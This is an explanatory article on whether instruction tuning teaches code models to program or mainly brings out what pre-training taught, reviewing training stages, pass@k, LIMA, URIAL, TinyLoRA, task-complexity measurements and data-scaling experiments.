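# Does instruction tuning teach code models to program, or bring out what pre-training taught them?

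## How code models are trained and how their ability is measured

Code models are large language models that write computer programs. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines code generation as producing source code from a task described in ordinary language. Code models power GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and similar tools. Their success rates on HumanEval, an early and widely used set of programming problems, rose quickly from single digits to over 95 per cent, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

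Developers first train a code model to continue text and code, using trillions of words of both. They then train it much more briefly to answer requests. Researchers disagree about what the shorter training contributes. Some hold the superficial alignment hypothesis, that the model gets nearly all its programming knowledge from the first stage and later training makes that knowledge usable. Others think later training also teaches the model things it did not know. The answer bears on whether a few good examples are enough for a model to handle a new programming language or library, or whether it needs a large body of new material.

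### The stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. Training reduces the loss

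L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over every token in the text. Correctness does not enter into it. A buggy file on GitHub counts for as much as a working one.

Few developers publish what goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, for its open model family Olmo 3, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these figures for the 7-billion-weight version that reasons before it answers:

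| Stage | Total data | Code within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion tokens | 409 billion tokens from GitHub |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | about 20 billion tokens, half of it Python rewritten by a language model |
| Instruction tuning | 2.27 million examples | about 669,000 examples |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of responses | about 23,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 23,000 prompts |

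Web pages make up three quarters of the pre-training text and code about 7 per cent. Pre-training still includes more code than all the later stages together. The developers had 137 billion tokens of suitable code and used them about three times over.

Mid-training is a late phase of pre-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses less data than the phase before it and more than the phase after. The amount of data varies widely. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models were trained on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training data, then 5 trillion of higher quality, then hundreds of billions from long documents. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical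 Report* (2026) describes mid-training a newer, code-specialised model on trillions of tokens in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories.

A major reason for mid-training is to train models on whole repositories. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) explains that pre-training usually uses stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, whereas a repository or the history of its changes can run to hundreds of thousands. The paper's recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models uses stretches of 256,000 tokens, and its largest source of data is code changes that programmers proposed on GitHub, together with the discussion around them. Many developers also add questions with answers, which blurs the line between mid-training and the next stage. Olmo 3's mid-training mix, for example, contains about 6 billion tokens of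 instructions with responses. Mid-training has large effects. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's average score on a set of code benchmarks rose from 29.8 before it to 39.7 after.

Continued pre-training keeps the next-token objective but starts from a model that has already been trained and uses narrower material, such as code in one programming language. OpenAI made Codex, the first model behind GitHub Copilot, this way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained models of the GPT-3 family on 100 billion tokens of Python. They called this fine-tuning, as many did at the time. The 12-billion-weight GPT model had solved none of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and the Codex model of that size solved 28.8 per cent. Starting from GPT made training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, gave no better final result than starting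 from random weights, possibly because the body of code was so large.

A model at this point is a base model. It continues documents, and a document in its training data might contain this:

```python
import re

def slugify(title):
    """Turn a title into a URL slug."""
    title = title.lower().strip()
    return re.sub(r"[^a-z0-9]+", "-", title).strip("-")

def truncate(text, limit=80):
```

Instruction tuning uses pairs of a request and a good response. For the same function, the request might be: "Write a Python function that turns an article title into a URL slug, with single hyphens between the words." The response would then be:

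```python
import re

def slugify(title):
    title = title.lower().strip()
    return re.sub(r"[^a-z0-9]+", "-", title).strip("-")

# slugify("Hello, World!") returns "hello-world"
```

The pair and the file contain the same programming content. The pair also links a request to a solution, and its response stops when the job is done, while the file continues into the next function. As *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) explains, special markers separate the request from the response, and the model still learns to predict the next token, but the loss is summed over only the response tokens. This training, together with any further post-training, produces an instruct model.

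Chen and colleagues had already tried something close to this with Codex-S, a variant of Codex. They collected about 50,000 problems with correct solutions, trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens and ignored the loss on the problem statement. First-attempt success on HumanEval rose from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent. They had discarded every candidate problem that Codex failed to solve in 100 attempts, so Codex-S trained only on problems that Codex could already solve at least sometimes. Tuning sets have since grown. Singhal and colleagues tune on 33 billion or 100 billion tokens, as many as some developers use for mid-training, so "a little tuning" no longer accurately describes what happens to a commercial model.

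Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. The inner dimension, here 16, is the rank, and it limits how complex a change the tuning can make. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, list the success of such small additions among the reasons people give for thinking tuning is superficial.

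Preference tuning, which many developers add next, shows the model a better and a worse response to the same request and widens the gap between their probabilities. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own programs, without example answers. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, and software runs each program against test cases. The reward is either the share of tests passed, or 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, a program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose one program in eight passes under the all-or-nothing rule. The average is 0.125, so the passing program has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others −0.125, and training makes the first more probable and the rest less so. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the procedure drops the group, so the model cannot learn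 directly from a problem it never solves.

The method needs many problems with reliable tests. The Qwen team made about 800,000 such problems, largely by planting bugs in working repositories and keeping the ones that made existing tests fail.

### What a code model may know

The short function above draws on several kinds of knowledge. The most basic is syntax, such as the colon after the function's name and arguments, the indentation and the quotation marks. Another is knowledge of libraries, which is more arbitrary. Nobody could work out from general principles that Python's `re.sub` takes the pattern, the replacement and the text in that order. A third is knowledge of algorithms, such as binary search, which carry over from one language to another. A programmer must also apply this knowledge to the request, and see that "URL slug" calls for replacing each run of spaces and punctuation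 with one hyphen. Finally, the programmer must know what form the answer should take: a single function or a whole file, with or without an explanation, and where to stop. Base models are weak on the form of the answer even when their code is right. Chen and colleagues cut off Codex's output at the start of the next function or class because the model would otherwise have kept writing.

Knowledge and capability are easily confused in this debate, but they should be kept separate. Knowledge is information, such as the order of a function's arguments. A capability is the ability to solve a class of tasks, which usually takes many pieces of knowledge and some skill in combining them. An experiment with Codex shows the difference. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex for programs that chained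 several together. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. Codex could evidently write the individual steps but could not reliably combine them.

Tuning might repair a weakness of that kind without adding any new facts about Python. Whether that counts as "teaching" depends on whether one means teaching knowledge or teaching capabilities. The best-known statement of the superficial alignment hypothesis groups "knowledge and capabilities" together without defining either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this lack of definitions caused much of the confusion, because supporters and critics have been testing different claims.

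### Benchmarks and pass@k

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues (2021) released with Codex, consists of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 tests check whether the model's version works. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to most published exercises. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), by Austin and colleagues (2021), has about a thousand short, beginner-level tasks. LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues (2024), collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so evaluators can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends.

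Training that barely changes a model's score on one benchmark can raise it much more on another. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, the score on HumanEval+, an older benchmark that adds more tests to HumanEval, rose from 90.0 after instruction tuning to 91.4 after reinforcement learning. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 75.8 to 83.5 between the same two stages.

The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Pass@1 is thus the chance of success at the first attempt. One could draw k programs and see whether any works, but the result would vary a lot from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

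pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct program. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If 2 out of 10 programs for a problem are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them include neither correct program, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67. It is too low on average, so researchers prefer the formula above.

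The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing a base model and its instruct version at the same temperature may therefore be unfair to one of them.

### Elicitation and acquisition

Elicitation means making a model reliably use knowledge or skill it already has, while acquisition means giving it new knowledge or skill through training. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the base model.

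If tuning has only elicited an ability, a base model should come close to the instruct model when given a good prompt, perhaps one with a few solved examples. Many samples from the base model should also include a correct program for nearly every problem the instruct model can solve, so the gap in pass@k should close as k grows. If the ability is new, the base model should stay behind whatever the prompt, and the gap should remain at large k. The prompting test is valid only if the prompt doesn't supply the missing information. For example, a base model given a page of documentation for an unfamiliar library may succeed without having known the library beforehand.

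Meta's Code Llama models of 2023 fit the first pattern. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) gives their HumanEval scores:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 36.0 | 69.4 | 89.8 |
| 13B instruct | 42.7 | 71.6 | 91.6 |
| 34B base | 48.8 | 76.8 | 93.0 |
| 34B instruct | 41.5 | 77.2 | 93.5 |

Tuning raised pass@1 by almost seven points in the smaller model and lowered it by about seven in the larger, but at 100 samples the tuned and untuned versions of each model score within two points of each other. Continued pre-training on code, by contrast, made a large difference at 100 samples. Chen and colleagues report that GPT models without it scored near zero at both one and 100 samples, while the 12-billion-weight Codex reached 72 per cent at 100. However, HumanEval is a lenient test of whether tuning only brings out existing ability. Its problems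 are short and in Python, which is abundant in the pre-training data, so instruction tuning had little to add, and scores above 90 leave little room for a gap to show.

A base model's failures are harder to interpret than its successes, and one failed attempt is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Chan and colleagues argue that its output may not be an attempt at a correct answer, because its training rewards likely text, and a textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. Their argument concerns logical reasoning, but Codex behaved similarly with code. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse programs than it was able to, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The effect was stronger in larger models.

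Counting success after very many attempts can overstate a model's ability, because a language model gives every token some probability and with unlimited samples would eventually produce any program. This hardly matters at the usual values of k, because random choice among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 50-token program only once in 10²⁵⁰ tries. But researchers have not agreed on how rare success can be and still count as ability. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand samples and its instruct version solves it nine times in ten, one researcher can call that elicitation, and another can fairly say that the model has learned to do something it could not do in practice before.

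The amount of training needed is a second kind of evidence. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same score on a test before tuning. Tuning may reveal the difference, since a latent ability may need very little data to bring out, whereas a new one has to be learned from the data.

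## The view that tuning brings out what pre-training taught

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the superficial alignment hypothesis its name and usual wording in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model is trained on tutorials, forum answers, exam papers and half-finished scripts, and it can continue any of them. On this view, tuning teaches it to respond to a request with something like a good forum answer, while the ability to write the code in that answer comes from pre-training.

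Some later writers keep the idea of elicitation but reject the word "superficial". Manning, which publishes a textbook on post-training, compares the process to a Formula 1 team getting more speed from a fixed chassis. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, calls the original hypothesis wrong. Its example is a base model that learns to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and then scores higher on many other reasoning tests. This greatly changes what the model can do in practice, even if it could already do every step of the reasoning.

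Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with those of simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states. When the task was to judge whether a negated statement was true, the classifiers were right almost every time, even for base models that answered badly, and post-training repaired the models' answers. When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the internal states again held the information, but post-training made the answers worse on average. Neither task involves code, but the first is a clear case of tuning bringing out what a model had already learned, and the second shows that tuning can also obscure such knowledge.

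If the hypothesis holds for code, a small set of good examples should bring a base model close to its instruct version, and more examples should add little. Training on solutions the model wrote itself should work nearly as well as training on an expert's, a prediction that several experiments on code have tested. Tuning should also fail to help where pre-training left a gap. For example, if a library came out after the pre-training data ends, tuning the model to answer politely will not teach it the order of arguments in the library's functions.

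### Few examples, few weights or a good prompt

LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues tuned on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took most of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote the others themselves, and used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples.

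Two follow-up experiments test the hypothesis more directly. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller model gave better answers, as rated by ChatGPT, when its tuning data had higher-quality answers or more varied questions, but not when they increased the amount of Stack Exchange data 16-fold. They also added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, which had contained none. The share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model much about the subjects people discuss, so the model probably had most of the ability already.

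There is much less evidence on programming. Zhou and colleagues took only 200 of their 1,000 examples from technical Stack Exchange sites, and the 75 sites they sampled covered mathematics, physics and other subjects as well as programming. They reported no results on coding benchmarks. Their raters chose the answer they preferred, a method that favors clear layout and a helpful tone, while a test suite checks only whether code works. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used benchmarks with right and wrong answers, including coding, and found that scores kept rising with more examples.

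A second argument is that tuning needs to change very few numbers. Even at its lowest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers on an 8-billion-weight model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this drastically with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions, roughly the patterns it responds to most. The matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share, so it can do little more than recombine directions already prominent in the model.

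Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95 per cent. Supervised tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may already have stored the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

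The result is striking but weak evidence about instruction tuning, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. In a second set of runs, with a baseline taken from earlier work, the same model improved from 88.2 to 91.8 per cent, so much of the 15-point gain may come from the prompt and the answer format. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

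The third argument does not rely on training a model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a tuned model's choice of tokens differs from its base model's. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

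These percentages would be weaker evidence if they came from code. At the same rate, a 200-token program would contain about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one wrong token can make a program fail. The method also helps the base model by always having it continue text that the tuned model wrote. If that text has just opened a loop over a sorted list, the base model only has to continue the tuned model's algorithm.

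Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample exchanges. They put it before each request to a base model and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, depth and safety. Llama-2-70B with the prompt averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its official chat version, and Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 against 4.44. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its chat version, 4.33 against 4.47. Open models, including those with the URIAL prompt, remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues wrote that tuning might still be necessary for both.

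Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. These are some of their scores for coding:

| Model | Base model with URIAL prompt | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 4.60 | 4.35 |
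| Mixtral-8x22B | 5.25 | 7.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.35 | 7.85 |
| GPT-4 | 5.55 | 8.55 |

With the prompt, base models beat their instruct versions only for the two models that Lin and colleagues had used to make their case. For the other models, the instruct versions led by a wide margin. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompt. None of its three examples involves programming or includes a follow-up question, and prompted base models did worst overall on follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the overall gap with better examples, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. A fairer test for code would use a prompt full of solved programming problems and run the programs the models write.

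### Task complexity

The three arguments are hard to compare because 1,000 examples, 13 numbers and a 1,011-token prompt are in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all three on one scale by using the length of the shortest computer program that makes a model perform a task well.

In their definition, a task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule S for scoring outputs. For programming, an input x could be a request for a Python function and an output y the code, with S(x, y) equal to 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it does not. A program P that takes requests and returns code then has the score

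score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))],

the average over requests drawn with the given probabilities. In this example the score is simply pass@1. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

For δ = 80 per cent, such a program would have to contain everything needed to understand requests in English and write correct Python, so it would presumably be enormous. The picture changes if the program may also read the weights θ of a language model free of charge:

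C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

Now P has to supply only what the model lacks, or what it takes to make the model use what it has. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task at that score:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If a program for a task needed a billion bits without the pre-trained model and 5,000 with it, the model would supply all but 5,000 of the bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a short program is enough to get a high score from a pre-trained model on many complex tasks of practical interest.

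Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because task complexity generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, and no algorithm can compute that in general. Researchers can only look for short programs. If they find one of 5,000 bits that reaches 80 per cent, then C(T_80% | θ) is at most 5,000, but a shorter one may exist. The measured values are therefore upper bounds, which can show that a task is simple given a model but not that it is complex. Finding the shortest program without a model is harder still, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not measure C(T_δ) or the information I(T_δ; θ).

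### How examples, adapters and prompts become programs

Each of the older arguments gives a recipe for a program. Its length is the size of a short Python script plus the size of whatever the script has to carry with it:

| Method | What the program carries | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on examples | Compressed training examples | Unpacks the examples, trains the model on them, then answers |
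| Adapter (LoRA) | The trained numbers, usually 16 bits each | Adds them to the model's weights, then answers |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Unpacks the prompt, puts it before each request, then answers |

The language model itself compresses the examples and prompts, using arithmetic coding. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Predictable text therefore takes few bits. Most of the code in a training example for a familiar Python library would take little space, but the function names and arguments in an example for an unknown library would take much more, because the model could not predict them.

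Adapters are expensive by comparison. A rank-16 LoRA for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 2.1 million bits, or 262 kilobytes.

The count leaves out the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could train an adapter on 395,000 mathematics examples and count only the adapter. This is fair, because anything the adapter learned from those examples has to be stored in it. They also treat Python and all its libraries as part of the computer, so library code adds nothing to the count.

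### What the measurements found

The experiments used three openly published models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. With an empty prompt, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. The best programs of this length are mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt alone takes 3,704 bits. That would leave only about 650 bits (some 80 bytes) for what the prompt adds. This is too little to hold a body of mathematical knowledge, so the model was not missing such knowledge on most of these problems.

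Other tasks gave similar results. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as using no commas, all three models needed slightly more than 10⁷ bits, about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts. Medium-length programs trained the model on a few examples, and the longest used adapters.

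Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. The best score any of their programs got from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent with random weights, before any training, and 67.6 per cent with pre-trained weights. Pre-training made good performance possible, but reaching the maximum took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. With post-trained weights, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, brought almost no further gain.

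The drop looks even larger for SmolLM3, but it is based on a program size that is probably a very loose upper bound. The program that brought the pre-trained model to its best GSM8K score was about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full new copy of the model's 3 billion weights. Those weights came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training would in principle need only a few megabytes. The Olmo figures are a better guide to the size of the effect.

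Supporters can also use the framework to answer some critics. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argued that post-training does more than adjust style, because superficial changes alone left a base model well behind its tuned version on GSM8K. It counted as superficial only what a model could gain from retraining its output layer, the last step before it chooses a token. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining this layer gives programs that are longer and less accurate than their best ones. A prompt can be far shorter and work better, so poor results from retraining the output layer do not prove that the model lacked the knowledge.

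Their answer to the finding that scores keep rising with more data is less complete. They define a task's complexity relative to a target score, so a task can be simple at 70 per cent and complex at 90. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and even their largest programs did not substantially improve on that. Defining complexity this way makes the hypothesis consistent with the critics' data, but it also weakens the claim. The original wording covered almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, while the new version requires only that many tasks become simple at some high score.

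### How far the results reach

None of the tasks is programming. GSM8K problems take a few steps of arithmetic and have a single number as the answer, whereas a program may need dozens of correct decisions and exact names. The definition also sets no limit on what counts as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between length and score rather than choose a limit. Nearly any program is short compared with the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo3-7B's pre-training. A stricter comparison would be with the length of a manual for the skill.

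A more serious problem with the comparison between pre-trained and post-trained models is that post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included the GSM8K training problems and data for IFEval's rules. If this taught the models something new about these tasks, that knowledge is now in the weights, which the program can read without getting longer. The program would get shorter whether post-training had elicited an old skill or added a new one, so a shorter program doesn't by itself support the intuition that post-training adds little new information, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues connect to their results in their paper's plain-language summary. They acknowledge that the overlap may explain part of the drop in length, and they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of sentence meaning, but neither is close to programming.

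Mid-training adds to the uncertainty because it took place between the pre-trained and post-trained checkpoints. For SmolLM3, the stages between the two checkpoints used another 3.2 trillion tokens, so the change cannot all be credited to post-training.

The results for the pre-trained models do not have this problem and are the best support for the hypothesis. For these models, the program has to supply everything their weights lack, and a few hundred bytes were enough for most of GSM8K.

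### The same measurement on code

A version for programming would keep the definitions and replace the mathematics problems with coding problems, scored by running tests. Researchers would start from a base model and set δ at the score of its instruct version. They would look for the shortest program that brings the base model up to that score, trying prompts with solved problems, small sets of instruction examples and adapters. If a kilobyte or two were enough, the base model would have needed very little from instruction tuning to reach that score on those problems.

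The most useful test would compare familiar with unfamiliar material. It might include one task with ordinary Python problems that appeared after the model's training data ends, one in a programming language that the data barely covers, and one that uses a library released later. If the elicitation view is right, the program for ordinary Python should be short. For the new language or library, the program would have to contain the missing rules and names, so its length should be close to that of a compressed manual.

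The rules would have to count the library under test towards a program's length. Python libraries don't count at present, so a program could import the new library and read its built-in documentation without the documentation adding to its length. The problems would also have to be numerous and separate from the training examples. Otherwise a program could store the answers, which would take little space for a benchmark as small as HumanEval.

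If each coding problem comes with a few sample inputs and outputs, a script of a few hundred bytes can have the model write 100 programs, run them all and return one that gives the right outputs, a shortcut that school mathematics mostly lacks. The larger Code Llama base model solved nearly twice as many HumanEval problems within 100 attempts as on the first. The script might capture some of that difference without teaching the model anything. Researchers would have to report results with and without repeated sampling, because an instruct model that succeeds on the first attempt needs much less computation.

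Even then, a short program could give the model new information. Three arguments can come in six orders, so specifying the one a function uses takes less than three bits. Without those bits, every call to the function may fail. Task complexity measures how much information is missing, but a programmer may care more about whether the model could have worked it out for itself. For a new library, a one-kilobyte program could count as superficial adaptation by this measure and still contain facts the model had never seen.

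## The view that tuning also teaches new skills

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis accept that a code model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, but they reject the claim that later tuning teaches only format and style. In their view, a model that trains on thousands of worked solutions also gets better at skills such as breaking a problem into steps or choosing an algorithm. One way to test this is to keep adding training examples. The model's score should soon level off if it lacks only format, but keep rising if it is learning a skill.

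### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues ran this test on base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They avoided instruct models because those had probably already been trained extensively on the same tasks. For each task they tuned separate copies of a model on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or on the whole dataset if it was smaller. They trained all the weights and went through the data three times. The test prompts contained no solved examples.

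For code, they used up to 10,000 programming exercises with solutions from a set called StarCoder Self-Align, and tested the models on HumanEval+. The other tasks were GSM8K, questions that need two facts in sequence, and following detailed instructions. Scores rose with the amount of data, and the researchers fitted them with a power law,

P = a × D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent and D is the number of examples. The constant a is the score the curve gives for a single example. The constant b sets how fast the score grows: ten times more data multiplies it by 10^(1/b), whatever the starting point. For Llama-3-8B on code, b is 23.43, and 10^(1/23.43) is 1.10, so the score rises by about 10 per cent of itself. For Llama-2-7B, b is 7.11 and the rise is about 38 per cent. The scores in this table are calculated from the fitted curves:

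| Base model | a | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Rise for ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.10 | 17.47 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 29.0 | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.95 | 7.11 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 38% |

All three models kept improving beyond 1,000 examples, the size of LIMA's whole training set, which counts against the claim that a small set is enough. But the gains are modest. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's 164 problems, so the improvement of about four points from 1,000 to 10,000 examples means about six more problems solved.

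### Format errors and reasoning errors

A rising score does not show what a model is learning, so Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check each wrong answer separately for format and reasoning errors, and mathematics answers for arithmetic errors as well. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that models do not learn all their capabilities in pre-training.

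The analysis covered only mathematics and two-step questions, so it is indirect evidence about code. Part of the argument is that the total number of mistakes follows the number of reasoning errors very closely, with an r² of 0.98 for mathematics (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). This is weak evidence, because a wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains a reasoning error, so the two numbers would move together anyway. The r² for format errors was almost as high, at 0.93. The paper also says that models can improve their reasoning in post-training, "or learn to apply it effectively", and the second possibility is elicitation.

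In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K mathematics problems. The chat-tuned copy solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test and the mathematics-tuned copy solved 46.5 per cent. On two-step questions, they scored 21 and 36 per cent respectively. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the mathematics problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the chat-tuned copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics-tuned copy's answer 0.24 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for LIMA's evidence, which rests on comparisons of that kind.

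The 32-point gap shows that learning to answer politely and clearly does not make a model good at mathematics. It does not show whether the mathematics examples taught a new skill or brought out one the model already had. A thousand examples is a small number, and they may mainly have shown the model how to lay out a calculation.

The closest equivalent for code points towards elicitation. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) describes tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on 8,454 programs to trace how a program runs and work out which functions call which. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and wrong items, the smallest model rose from 9.5 to 65.1, the middle one from 27.1 to 68.4 and the largest from 46.6 to 71.2. The paper attributes most of the small models' remaining errors to bookkeeping, which the training examples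 correct, and says that tuning on so few programs cannot create the ability to reason about what code means. The gap between the smallest and largest models shrank from 37 points to about six, as one would expect if tuning had mostly removed a shared obstacle.

### What a better base model gains

In the code results of Raghavendra and colleagues, the best base model had the smallest proportional gain. This partly favours the elicitation view, since tuning has less to add if pre-training has already supplied most of the ability. But the three models gained almost the same number of points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples added 3.8 points for Llama-3-8B, 3.6 for Mistral-7B and 4.0 for Llama-2-7B.

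The gap between the two models' scores is better evidence for the importance of pre-training. Llama-3-8B scores more than twice as high after 100 examples as Llama-2-7B does after 10,000. If Llama-2-7B's curve continued, it would need about 3.6 million examples to reach that score. Both models had the same tuning, so the difference must come from earlier training.

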